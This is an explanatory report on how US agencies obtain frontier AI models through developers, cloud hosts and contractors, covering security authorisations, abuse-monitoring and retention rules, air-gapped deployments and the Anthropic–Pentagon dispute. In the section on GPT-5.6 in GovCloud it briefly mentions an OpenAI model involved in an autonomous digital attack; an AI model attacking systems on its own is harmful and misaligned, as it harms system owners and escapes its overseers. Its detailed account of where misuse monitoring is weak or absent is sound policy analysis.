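# Who Controls Government Access to Frontier AI Models: Developer, Cloud Host and Customer

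## Who are the three parties, and what counts as an access decision?

A government agency that uses a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at the time, usually depends on at least two companies to get it. The developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the model and owns its weights, the learned numbers a computer needs to run it. The cloud host supplies the data centres and software that run the model for the customer. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft host other companies' models, and Google hosts its own. The government customer is the agency that buys and uses the model.

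"The customer" is really several government bodies with different roles. In the US Department of War (the current name of the Department of Defense, or "the Pentagon"), the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed the main agreements with developers. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) decides which cloud services are secure enough for military data, and officials in each part of the department then decide whether to accept the risk of using them. The government also regulates the companies it buys from, which is a separate role.

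A fourth party, a prime contractor, often stands between the agency and the other two companies. It holds the agency's contract and supplies the model inside its own product. The best-known case is Palantir, a data-analysis company whose Maven Smart System the military already used. Such a company already has a government-approved secure environment and users who work in its software. Under DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), the prime contractor is also responsible for the security compliance of every subcontractor beneath it, which gives the agency one firm to hold accountable.

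The Pentagon has also dealt directly with developers. On July 14, 2025, CDAO (2025) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) to build prototypes, each worth up to $200 million. But developers with direct contracts did not necessarily deliver their models directly. In the same announcement, CDAO listed several platforms, including Maven, through which military staff were already getting commercial models.

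### Unclassified, Secret and Top Secret systems

US agencies keep data of different sensitivity on separate systems. Unclassified systems hold everything from public web pages to sensitive records that the law requires agencies to protect. Secret and Top Secret systems hold classified information on their own networks. AWS opened GovCloud, its region for sensitive unclassified work, in 2011. It added a Top Secret region in 2014, which is "air-gapped" (cut off from outside networks), and a Secret region in 2017. A model that runs in a host's commercial data centres is therefore not available on a classified network until somebody installs it there.

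Somebody also has to check a cloud service's security before an agency can put its data there. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the common civilian scheme. An accredited outside assessor tests the service against a standard list of controls, and other agencies can reuse the result. The Pentagon builds on FedRAMP with its own scale of Impact Levels, which DISA defines by the sensitivity of the data and the harm that losing it would cause.

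| Impact Level | Data it covers | Starting point for the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public data and some low-sensitivity unclassified data | FedRAMP Moderate |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which law or policy requires agencies to safeguard | FedRAMP Moderate or High, plus Pentagon controls |
| 5 | Controlled information needing more protection, and unclassified national security systems | FedRAMP High, plus Pentagon controls |
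| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | FedRAMP High, plus controls for classified data |

DISA's scale stops at Secret. Pentagon announcements also mention an "Impact Level 7", which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

Approval takes two steps. DISA first grants a provisional authorisation, which covers a specific service rather than the company that sells it. An application running on an approved cloud still needs its own authorisation. An official at the customer agency then grants an authority to operate, accepting the remaining risk for that agency's data and use. At Impact Level 4 and above, a part of the Pentagon must also sponsor the service before DISA will consider it, so a developer cannot apply alone. These approvals and Impact Levels concern the security of data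 and systems, not how well a model answers or what an agency may ask it to do.

### Three supply routes

In the simplest arrangement, the developer sells its own service directly to the agency. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, 2026 that ChatGPT Enterprise and its programming interface had obtained FedRAMP Moderate authorisation. The government had helped. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA, 2025), which runs much of federal purchasing, said that FedRAMP would prioritise conversational AI services, and FedRAMP put ChatGPT Enterprise first on its priority list. Even when the developer sells directly, the service may run on another company's infrastructure. DISA's guide allows for one company's application running on a second company's cloud in a third company's building, and applies the relevant requirements to all three.

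The developer can also sell to an agency through a cloud host. Amazon Bedrock is the AWS service that offers models from several developers, so an agency that already has an AWS account can choose among them. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Bedrock does not retain customers' queries or share them with the models' developers. This protects the agency's secrets but lets the developer see little of what the agency is doing. OpenAI added this route in March 2026, when it agreed to sell its models to US agencies through AWS for classified and unclassified work, according to CNA.

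The longest route runs through both a prime contractor and a host. Anthropic, Palantir and AWS announced an early example in November 2024. Anthropic supplied its general-purpose model, Claude. Palantir added it to its AI Platform and ran it in an environment that DISA had accredited at Impact Level 6, and AWS provided the underlying cloud. Few companies held that accreditation at the time, which partly explains why a developer would accept two intermediaries. In April 2025 Anthropic also joined Palantir's FedStart programme to offer agencies the Claude application itself.

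One model can reach government customers through several routes. By the end of 2025, Claude was available both inside Palantir's product and on Bedrock in AWS's classified regions. If Palantir had dropped Claude, the model would still have been listed on Bedrock.

### Seven decisions

An access decision determines whether a given customer can use a given model in a given environment under given conditions. Claude's history in the US government includes seven such decisions. They usually come in the order below, though agencies and companies sometimes work on several at once.

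1. Release: the developer decides. It chooses whether to offer a model at all, and in which version. Anthropic built Claude Gov for national security users, and the Pentagon has used it since March 2025. The choice of version has practical effects. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix this.

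2. Security authorisation: government officials decide. GSA and the Pentagon cleared Claude in June 2025 for FedRAMP High and for Impact Levels 4 and 5.

3. Listing in a government region: the host decides, provided the developer is willing to supply the model. AWS opened Bedrock in its Top Secret cloud in January 2025 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Secret-East region came ten months later, with a different model, Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025) records. Each region has its own list.

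4. Enablement for an agency: the host switches the model on for a particular customer, or the prime contractor does so inside its own product. Listing puts a model on the menu, and enablement lets one agency order it. Outsiders can see very little of this step, because hosts announce new regions and models but seldom announce individual customers. If the host owes the developer any warning, this is the point at which it falls due.

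5. Access for the agency's users: the agency decides. The Pentagon runs a portal called GenAI.mil, which it intends for more than 3 million staff and contractors. Google's Gemini came first, in December 2025, and officials said then that Claude, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would follow. ChatGPT and Grok arrived on August 31, 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Claude never did, because the Pentagon and Anthropic had fallen out over the terms of use. It had held clearance at the portal's security level for more than a year.

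6. Updates: the developer makes the new version, the host or prime contractor installs it, and the customer may test it first. Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that the Pentagon can test models before deployment, and that Anthropic itself has no "kill switch" afterwards, Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported.

7. Withdrawal: any of the parties may start it, and the state may order it. President Trump told all federal agencies on February 27, 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. On September 10 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

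Signing a contract is not on the list of access decisions because it makes the later decisions possible but does not itself give anyone access. Press coverage often treats it as the moment of access. In May 2026 the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight companies, including both developers and hosts, that would deploy AI on Secret and more highly classified networks. The same day, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight were still settling the details, and the Pentagon gave no date for when anyone could start using the models.

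### Technical, contractual and legal control

Control over these decisions can be technical, contractual or legal. Technical control is the ability to carry out a decision directly, such as by installing the model, blocking a request or closing an account. Contractual control depends on who has agreed to what. Legal control is the state's power to order something regardless of the contracts.

A developer can prohibit a use by contract without being able to block it, and Claude Gov is the clearest documented case. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes that policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.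 Claude Gov did include a monitoring tool that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the tool could not block anything. On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's safeguards detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes stop it.

Conversely, a host may be able to shut down a service within minutes but still be bound by contract to keep it running.

Legal control can override both, but it also has limits. During the dispute with Anthropic, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without its restrictions. He then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier's products from its systems and contracts. The California court ruled in August 2026 that the measures against Anthropic were unlawful, but accepted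 that the Pentagon may choose its own vendor. A separate challenge was still before a federal appeals court in Washington in September. Even an uncontested order needs people to carry it out. The presidential order took an afternoon to issue, but engineers were still moving classified work to other models more than six months later.

### The public record

Nearly all the detailed public evidence on these arrangements is American, and much of it exists only because of lawsuits. The court rulings are the most reliable source on how Claude reached the Pentagon. Their facts rest heavily on statements by Anthropic's staff, but the government had strong reason to challenge those statements and mostly did not. The *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) notes, for instance, that the Pentagon offered no evidence against Anthropic's account of their earlier working relationship.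 Company announcements are reliable enough on which models a host has listed and where, but much less reliable on how well any safeguard works.

The contracts themselves are harder to get. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, covering the four July 2025 agreements and later amendments. The government had heavily redacted many of the pages. Only OpenAI's papers included a contract for classified networks, and The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalents from the other companies. Even the unredacted text may not match the final contracts. Two documents contained a request that OpenAI minimise its models' refusals, but both OpenAI and the Pentagon said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision.

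*Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Senator Warren's office, 2026) also pressed the Pentagon in July on how little it tells lawmakers and the public about its use of these tools. The OpenAI amendment of February 27, 2026 has a "System Oversight" section that might well settle who can monitor the model once it is running, but the government redacted all of it.

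## How does a model reach a government network, and who holds each technical control?

On Amazon Bedrock, the route with the fullest public documentation, AWS, not the developer, runs the model. After the developer delivers its software, AWS makes what it calls a "deep copy" and puts it in a deployment account that AWS's Bedrock team owns and operates. AWS keeps one such account per developer in every region that offers Bedrock. The agency sends prompts and receives answers through its own AWS account. According to AWS's *Data protection*, developers cannot enter the deployment accounts, so they cannot see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and outputs.

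Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* also says that Anthropic staff have no access to the infrastructure that runs the model. Both companies have a commercial reason to reassure customers, but Anthropic has also sworn in court that it has no remote access to the Claude models the Pentagon uses, and a false statement there would have serious consequences.

For GovCloud, AWS makes a broader claim, which it calls "Zero Operator Access". It says nobody at AWS or the developer can reach prompts, outputs or model weights during inference, while the model is producing an answer. AWS bases this claim on its Nitro server hardware, which isolates the model from other systems and lets AWS check cryptographically that a machine is running the right software. The claim covers only inference, and for some models AWS stores traffic afterwards and its staff may read part of it.

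### Permissions and logs

In commercial regions, any AWS account with the right purchasing permissions can use Bedrock's models, but in GovCloud an administrator has to enable them manually by selecting the model in the console and accepting the developer's licence. Each GovCloud account has a linked commercial account, which AWS uses for billing among other things, and AWS's *Request access to models* tells customers to enable an outside developer's model in both. For Anthropic's models, the administrator also fills in a form on the intended use, and the answers determine whether the agency gets access. The form is a light check that asks for the organisation's name, website and industry, whether the users are internal or external, and a description of the use. In commercial regions, customers get access as soon as they submit it.

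The agency then uses Identity and Access Management (IAM), AWS's permission system, to decide which of its people and programs may call the model. It can set a rule for a single user or for every account it owns. To bar a model, the agency has to write an explicit denial, because if it only cancels its agreement for the model, the next call from a user with the right permissions creates the agreement again.

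The customer is also responsible for logging. Bedrock can record every prompt and output along with the identity that made the request, but AWS leaves this off by default. Once a customer turns it on, the customer owns the records, and neither AWS nor the developer can see them, according to *Capability 1. Providing developers and data scientists with secure access*, AWS guidance from 2024. Anthropic recommends that Bedrock customers keep activity logs for at least 30 days so they can investigate problems, but it can't access their accounts to check.

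Whoever holds the AWS account controls all of this. If a prime contractor holds it and the agency only uses the contractor's product, the contractor sets the permissions and keeps the logs.

### Who reads flagged prompts on Bedrock

AWS looks for misuse on Bedrock with classifiers, which are separate models that flag prohibited requests or outputs. The handling of flagged material changed twice in 2026.

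Abuse detection on Amazon Bedrock was originally fully automated. In the version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* still online in June 2026, AWS promised that no person would review prompts or outputs and that it would not store them. It reserved the right to send developers "classifier metrics". A developer might therefore learn that its model was being flagged more often, but not what users had asked.

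To use Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that no other setting was available. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 and classes it as a "Covered Model", one capable enough to need extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Covered Models* argues that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, so somebody has to keep past traffic for a time and search it. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher whom InfoQ quoted, objected that Bedrock's whole value had been its neutrality between customers and developers.

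Anthropic still requires human review as a condition of supplying the model, but AWS has since taken over the reviewing. Under the current rules in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps Fable traffic in its own systems for up to 30 days, its staff may review the traffic, and Anthropic receives none of it. The old data-sharing setting still exists but no longer shares any data.

AWS's rules for keeping and reviewing traffic differ by developer. According to the October 2026 text of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* in AWS's European documentation, AWS keeps all traffic for Fable 5 and 5.1, but human review is possible only for traffic that its classifiers flag. For OpenAI's models, except four with public weights, AWS keeps only flagged traffic and runs further automated checks on it. If AWS suspects a violation, it can ask the customer to explain, and it can suspend a customer who breaks the rules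 or does not reply.

An agency can refuse all this by setting its account to "zero data retention", so that AWS stores nothing, but Bedrock then blocks its requests to Fable. It can still use older models such as Claude Opus 4.8, for which AWS keeps no data regardless of the setting. An agency can also ban data retention on every account it owns, so that no individual office can opt back in.

Anthropic and the cloud hosts are building a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to avoid this trade-off. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, and Anthropic's automated systems search it for signs of serious misuse without Anthropic holding the data. Only the customer's staff review any flags, so the reviewers work for the organisation that may be misusing the model. That is reasonable for a bank worried about stolen passwords,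 but less reassuring when the concern is the customer's own conduct. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, more than 100 customers helped to develop the system, including some in the public sector. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention, which AWS offers through December 31, 2026.

Anthropic also states that its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems apply to all traffic for these models, including traffic under zero retention. Its staff cannot access the systems that run Claude on Bedrock, so the classifiers may be part of the software that AWS copies. Neither company says in its policy who would then update the classifiers or see their results.

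### What applies in GovCloud and the classified regions

Most of these statements extend to GovCloud. AWS's description of its deployment accounts covers every region with Bedrock, and the AWS guide to GovCloud lists only two differences: which models are available and which security approvals they hold. For everything else, the guide refers customers to the general documentation. AWS describes Zero Operator Access and the two-account procedure in text written specifically for GovCloud.

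The retention rules appear to apply in GovCloud too. AWS (2026) added Claude Fable 5.1 to GovCloud on September 1, 2026, and noted that its retention and safety-review policies apply "wherever they're offered". AWS staffs GovCloud with US citizens on US soil, but it does not specify in its review rules whether the same people read flagged government prompts.

Data can also leave GovCloud. AWS promises that customer data stays there, apart from a short list of technical details, but it also explains how a program in GovCloud can call a model in an ordinary commercial region, for instance to use one that GovCloud lacks. The prompt then goes to the commercial region, under that region's settings.

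There is much less public evidence about the Secret and Top Secret regions. AWS promised not to keep customers' queries or share them with developers when it launched Bedrock in the Top Secret region, well before it introduced the retention rules for Fable. In its notice for the AWS Secret-East region, AWS lists the models and asks customers to get in touch for more information. The rule about deployment accounts should also apply in the classified regions, since it covers every region with Bedrock, but AWS has not published a version for classified work. OpenAI says that it runs its own safety stack in its classified work for the Pentagon, which would give the developer a bigger role than AWS's standard documentation allows.

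### OpenAI models in Microsoft's government cloud

Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for government customers, in a service long called Azure OpenAI. In the design Microsoft published in 2023, Azure Government, its separate cloud for US agencies, connected directly to the commercial Azure network. Agencies reached the OpenAI service over Microsoft's own backbone, not the public internet. This design suggests that the models ran in the commercial cloud at the time.

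Microsoft both hosts the model and screens customers. Microsoft's *Insights into Generative AI Technology* explains to public-sector readers that the company restricted access to Azure OpenAI so that it could check customers' intended use. Microsoft set this condition itself, whereas the equivalent form on Bedrock exists because Anthropic asks for it.

Microsoft also uses software and its own staff to analyse prompts and outputs for harmful material and patterns of misuse. According to Microsoft's 2024 *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*, the human reviewers are authorised Microsoft employees who can open a prompt only after the monitoring system has flagged it. They look up individual requests by number from secured workstations, with temporary approval from a manager, and OpenAI's staff take no part in the process.

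Customers with highly sensitive data, likely including government agencies, can apply to Microsoft to switch off the storage and the human review. Microsoft warns that it may detect abuse less accurately without human review, so monitoring may be weakest for the customers whose work is most sensitive. It also says these customers should be ready to answer its notices to avoid an interruption.

Microsoft wrote these rules for its general service. They specify, for example, that reviewers for European deployments are located in Europe. They do not establish who, if anyone, reviews flagged content from Azure Government.

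### Google's models behind an air gap

Google sells a version of its Gemini models that runs in the customer's own building. The models run on Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, a set of server racks with Google's cloud software on them. Gemini became generally available on this system on August 27, 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption*, 2025). Sambi (2026), the Google vice president in charge of the product, says the system is fully disconnected and runs on hardware that Google supplies.

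To install an isolated system, Google surveys the site and a hardware company ships the racks. Someone downloads the software on a machine with internet access, carries it across on a portable drive and loads it onto the system. They then compare a checksum, a short code computed from the file, to make sure the software arrived intact. Google advertises the system as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity", with logging, monitoring and encryption keys on site. Google's *Generative AI overview* says that its generative models also run there without any connection to Google's cloud.

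The operator has day-to-day control. Google assigns the operator to install upgrades, fix faults and watch security alerts, while the customer's administrators typically decide who may use the system. Google's *Shared responsibility model* indicates that the operator can be Google or another company, whose duties depend on the contract. A Google model on an air-gapped network may therefore involve no Google staff once the system is running.

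An air gap first affects monitoring, because a developer outside it receives no live feed of prompts, flags or even usage figures. A classifier can still run inside the gap and block requests there, but its warnings go to local staff, and the developer learns only what they choose to send out. The developer also cannot compare one agency's traffic with other customers' traffic. Anthropic argues for storing data because it allows this kind of comparison, which is needed when a sophisticated attacker spreads the work over many sessions and accounts.

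Updates also arrive more slowly. When Google does not operate the system, its contract terms require the customer to download and install each new release within 30 days of notice. Google can also end maintenance for a piece of software with a year's notice, or sooner for a serious security risk. Somebody still has to carry each update in, so if researchers find a new way to bypass the model's safety training, the isolated copy stays vulnerable until then. The advantage for the agency is that the installed model does not depend on Google's servers, so an outage or a dispute outside the gap does not stop it.

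Not every secure government cloud works this way. AWS runs its air-gapped Top Secret region itself, so the air gap restricts the developer's access more than the host's. AWS GovCloud has no such air gap. When AWS added OpenAI's GPT-5.4 there in May 2026, it told customers they could call the model from any network location with the right credentials (AWS, 2026).

Google also sells a "connected" version for customers who want the model on site but can accept a link to Google. The customer buys and maintains the hardware, and Google installs and manages the software, according to Google's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. The model runs in confidential virtual machines, which keep data encrypted even while the computer is processing it. Google says this protects both the model's weights and the customer's prompts. An agency can therefore have the weights in its own building without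 being able to read or copy them.

### A service that the developer runs itself

Customers can also use Claude Platform on AWS, launched in May 2026, through the same AWS account (AWS, 2026). It looks similar to Bedrock on the bill, but Anthropic runs it instead of AWS, and customer data goes outside AWS's security boundary. AWS still handles logins, permissions and billing.

This changes nearly every technical control. Under Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic processes the prompts and outputs, sets the usage limits and applies its own retention policy, though customers can ask for zero retention. New models usually arrive there the same day as on Anthropic's own service, while Bedrock follows AWS's schedule, but the gap can be small. Anthropic added Fable 5.1 to its list of Covered Models on August 31, and AWS had the model in GovCloud the next day.

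AWS can still change or discontinue the service at any time, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms.

Agencies mostly can't use the developer-run version of a model for sensitive work. Anthropic directs customers who need FedRAMP High or Impact Level 4 or 5 to Bedrock. A developer can get government approval for its own service, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT Enterprise, but that approval was at FedRAMP Moderate. As data becomes more sensitive, agencies tend to use systems where the developer sees less.

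### The controls compared

The table gives the usual position for each arrangement. "The operator" means whichever company or agency team runs the air-gapped system.

| Technical control | Claude or GPT on Bedrock | OpenAI models on Azure | Gemini on air-gapped hardware | Claude Platform on AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the running copy of the weights? | AWS | Microsoft | The operator, usually at the agency's site | Anthropic |
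| Who can see prompts and outputs? | The agency; AWS staff for flagged Fable traffic | The agency; Microsoft staff for flagged traffic, unless exempt | The agency, and the operator if the contract allows | The agency and Anthropic |
| Who runs the classifiers? | AWS; Anthropic's role for Fable is unclear | Microsoft | The operator or the agency, if anyone | Anthropic |
| Who installs a new version? | AWS, after the developer delivers it | Microsoft, after OpenAI delivers it | The operator | Anthropic |
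| Who can cut off a customer? | AWS | Microsoft | The operator | Anthropic, or AWS by closing the login |

The agency can stop its own staff from using the model in all four cases.

The last row shows who can cut off access, but a developer that cannot do so itself may still be able to have it done. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users. InfoQ reported that Anthropic cited a US government export-control directive. Anthropic could not enter the deployment accounts, but it could ask AWS, which owned them. On an air-gapped system, the developer would have to ask the operator, which might be the customer.

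## Who decides which models an agency can use?

An agency can use a frontier model only if the developer, the cloud host, security officials and the agency each take a separate step. Any of them can stop the process, sometimes by doing nothing.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 took about two months to get through these steps. On April 27, 2026, Microsoft gave up exclusive rights that had kept most use of OpenAI's models through an API (the interface other software uses to call a model) on its own cloud. Amazon and OpenAI put GPT-5.4 on Bedrock as a preview the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers*. On June 3, AWS (2026) announced that GPT-5.4 was generally available in GovCloud's western region. On June 25, AWS announced in *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) that OpenAI's models there had approval at FedRAMP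 High and Impact Levels 4 and 5. Agencies that needed those approvals had to wait about three weeks after GPT-5.4 became available in GovCloud.

### The OpenAI–AWS agreement of March 2026

OpenAI confirmed on March 17, 2026 that it had agreed to sell its models to government through AWS. It had won a Pentagon contract for classified work in late February, and CNA reported that the AWS agreement would let OpenAI support the Pentagon under that contract. OpenAI had previously focused on unclassified government work, while AWS had run Secret and Top Secret cloud regions for years.

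The companies have not published the contract, so nearly everything else about it comes from press reports. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Teams With AWS to Strengthen Government Partnerships* summarizes a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, which cited two people with direct knowledge of the agreement. They said the companies had signed it the week before and that AWS would also sell OpenAI's products to government customers other than the Pentagon. ZDNet Korea, crediting The Information and TechCrunch, reported that AWS would supply the models through Bedrock, both in GovCloud and in its classified regions.

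An agency that already buys AWS services may be able to add OpenAI's models without negotiating a new contract with OpenAI, because AWS is the seller. When the models became generally available on Bedrock in June, Amazon charged the same prices as OpenAI and counted the spending toward customers' existing AWS contracts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI models now available on Amazon Web Services*.

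ZDNet Korea also reported that OpenAI chooses which models AWS may offer and can require extra safeguards for particular deployments. Under the reported terms, AWS must also notify OpenAI before enabling the models for sensitive customers such as intelligence agencies. *Velký obrat v AI byznysu. OpenAI získává přístup k americkým úřadům*, on the Czech technology site cdr.cz, gives a similar but vaguer account, in which OpenAI sets conditions of use and requires additional safeguards. Both accounts may well come from the same original story, so the second adds little confirmation. The companies reportedly confirmed the deal, but not these terms.

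If the reports are right, OpenAI can keep a model out of AWS's government business. It cannot add one on its own, because AWS still has to install and list it. The right to withhold a model also matters little for GPT OSS, OpenAI's two open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them. AWS added both to GovCloud on April 29, as it announced in *OpenAI GPT OSS and NVIDIA Nemotron Models Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

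The right to require safeguards is harder to assess because OpenAI and AWS have not disclosed what counts as a safeguard, whether AWS can refuse one, or whether the agency gets a say. AWS runs the models on Bedrock, so it would presumably have to install whatever safeguards OpenAI asked for. OpenAI also can't require safeguards for a deployment it doesn't know about, so this right depends partly on the notice term.

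Using these rights would probably put little of OpenAI's revenue at risk. One of The Information's sources expected the Pentagon deal to bring in only millions of dollars over 15 months, while OpenAI projected revenue of $30 billion for 2026. But the work is worth more to the company than its direct revenue, because large corporate customers often treat government contracts as evidence that a supplier is trustworthy. A public quarrel with an agency could damage that reputation.

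AWS had its own reasons to want a second major developer. Amazon had invested at least $4 billion in Anthropic, and Claude was one of the frontier models most deeply integrated into GovCloud, ZDNet Korea noted. After the Pentagon turned against Anthropic, AWS needed another model to offer military customers. Offering both developers' models lets AWS keep an agency's business even if the agency has a dispute with one of them.

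### Microsoft's exclusive rights

OpenAI could not have offered this route a year earlier, because Microsoft, its partner since 2019, had the exclusive right to host API access to OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. OpenAI (2025) announced a revised partnership on October 28, 2025, under which this exclusivity was to last until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence. An independent panel of experts would verify any claim that it had.

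The revision made an exception that let OpenAI provide API access on any cloud to US government national security customers. The companies did not define "national security customers" in their announcement. The term clearly includes the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, but probably not the Department of Agriculture.

The exclusivity still applied to everyone else. When OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that their October terms had not changed. Azure remained the only host for "stateless" API calls, in which the model keeps no memory of earlier calls. Stateless calls resulting from OpenAI's work with Amazon would also run on Azure.

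The March agreement with AWS therefore looks broader than the exception that made it possible. CNA reported that the agreement covered government agencies as well as defence, but the exception covered only national security customers. On a plain reading, AWS could have hosted OpenAI's models for the Pentagon but not for an ordinary civilian agency, unless unpublished terms allowed it.

That uncertainty lasted about six weeks, until Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27 that OpenAI could serve all its products to customers on any cloud. Axios reported that OpenAI gave up its share of Microsoft's revenue from the models in return. The original restriction, a commercial term between the two companies, had limited civilian agencies' choice of cloud regardless of how safe or secure a model was.

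OpenAI's products still launch first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support the capabilities they need and chooses not to. Microsoft also keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, although the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI may therefore have less say over what Microsoft offers to agencies than it reportedly has over AWS, but the companies have published too little of their agreement to be sure. The difference could affect many agencies because, as Washington Technology's *OpenAI announces availability across cloud providers* (2026) pointed out, the federal government still relies heavily on Microsoft.

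### GPT-5.6 in GovCloud

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family includes the flagship Sol, the mid-range Terra and the cheaper, faster Luna. On August 24, 2026, AWS added Terra and Luna to both GovCloud regions (*OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). AWS already offered all three models elsewhere on Bedrock, but it did not add Sol to GovCloud and gave no reason. AWS says Terra performs about as well as GPT-5.5, the previous flagship.

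By then, agencies that bought directly from OpenAI had been able to use GPT-5.6 for nearly three weeks. On August 4, Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that the GPT-5.6 models were available for government work through ChatGPT Enterprise. That service has FedRAMP authorisation only at the Moderate level. For sensitive work, OpenAI directs agencies to GovCloud or ChatGPT Gov. An agency with more sensitive data could therefore have to wait longer for GPT-5.6.

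Safety concerns could explain Sol's absence from the GovCloud release, but there is no direct evidence that they do. Kelley noted that one of OpenAI's advanced models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack only weeks earlier, and OpenAI reportedly can choose which models AWS sells to government. However, OpenAI was not withholding the entire GPT-5.6 family from government. Twelve days before the GovCloud release, AWS had begun offering Sol to approved security teams in a commercial region, with safeguards adjusted for defensive work.

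An ordinary delay is at least as plausible. In early June, AWS introduced GPT-5.4 in GovCloud as OpenAI's most capable model for professional work. Commercial customers could then use GPT-5.5 in one region, and AWS extended it to another on June 11. *OpenAI GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 models now available in US East* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's most capable model.

| OpenAI model | Bedrock in commercial regions, 2026 | Bedrock in GovCloud, 2026 |
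|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | April 28, as a preview | June 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | By August 12 | August 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By August 12 | Not in the August 24 release |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | August 12, approved customers only | Late November, approved customers only |

A shortage of computing capacity, an unfinished security review or a decision by OpenAI would each fit the public facts about the gap. Azure's right to launch products first does not explain it, because Sol was already on Bedrock in commercial regions. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did not reach GovCloud late, so not every flagship model is delayed there.

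### Who approves access to GPT-5.6 Cyber

Access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model that OpenAI trained specifically for security work, explicitly requires OpenAI's approval. The model helps specialists find software vulnerabilities, reproduce attacks that exploit them and develop fixes. OpenAI offers it as Daybreak Red. A companion service, Daybreak Blue, provides general models such as Sol with safeguards suited to defensive work.

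AWS (2026) explained the need for approval when it launched both services on Bedrock in August. A request to reproduce a vulnerability looks the same whether a defender or an attacker sends it, so general-purpose models usually refuse it. GPT-5.6 Cyber refuses less often, so the companies check identities more strictly, monitor use and control who gets access.

OpenAI approves the customer first. It requires customers to enrol in a programme called Daybreak Access (*Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026). AWS called the same step Trusted Access for Cyber in its model documentation, *Daybreak Red*. Applicants must tell OpenAI who they are, which organisation they represent and what they plan to do (Diario TI, *OpenAI lleva los modelos de ciberseguridad Daybreak a Amazon Bedrock*). OpenAI also expects them to control credentials, supervise use and have an incident response procedure.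 It bans unauthorised access to systems, data theft and destructive activity.

After OpenAI approves the application, the customer asks its AWS account team for access. AWS staff can advise on eligibility beforehand, but AWS's approval does not replace OpenAI's.

AWS brought GPT-5.6 Cyber to GovCloud in late November under the same two-step procedure, according to AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds GPT-5.6 Cyber access in AWS GovCloud (US)* (2026), which summarises AWS's announcement. A military office with a GovCloud account, the right security authorisation and money to spend would still need OpenAI's consent to use the model. OpenAI does approve such customers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) reports that 2,000 organisations and workspaces had access to Daybreak by early September, including defence organisations and law enforcement agencies.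 That figure covers all of Daybreak, so the number with access to the Cyber model may be much smaller.

OpenAI learns who its customers are when they enrol, but it learns much less about what they do afterwards. Under the terms AWS announced in August, Daybreak customers do not have to share their data with OpenAI, and they can ask AWS not to keep any of it. OpenAI's decision therefore rests largely on what applicants tell it about themselves and their plans.

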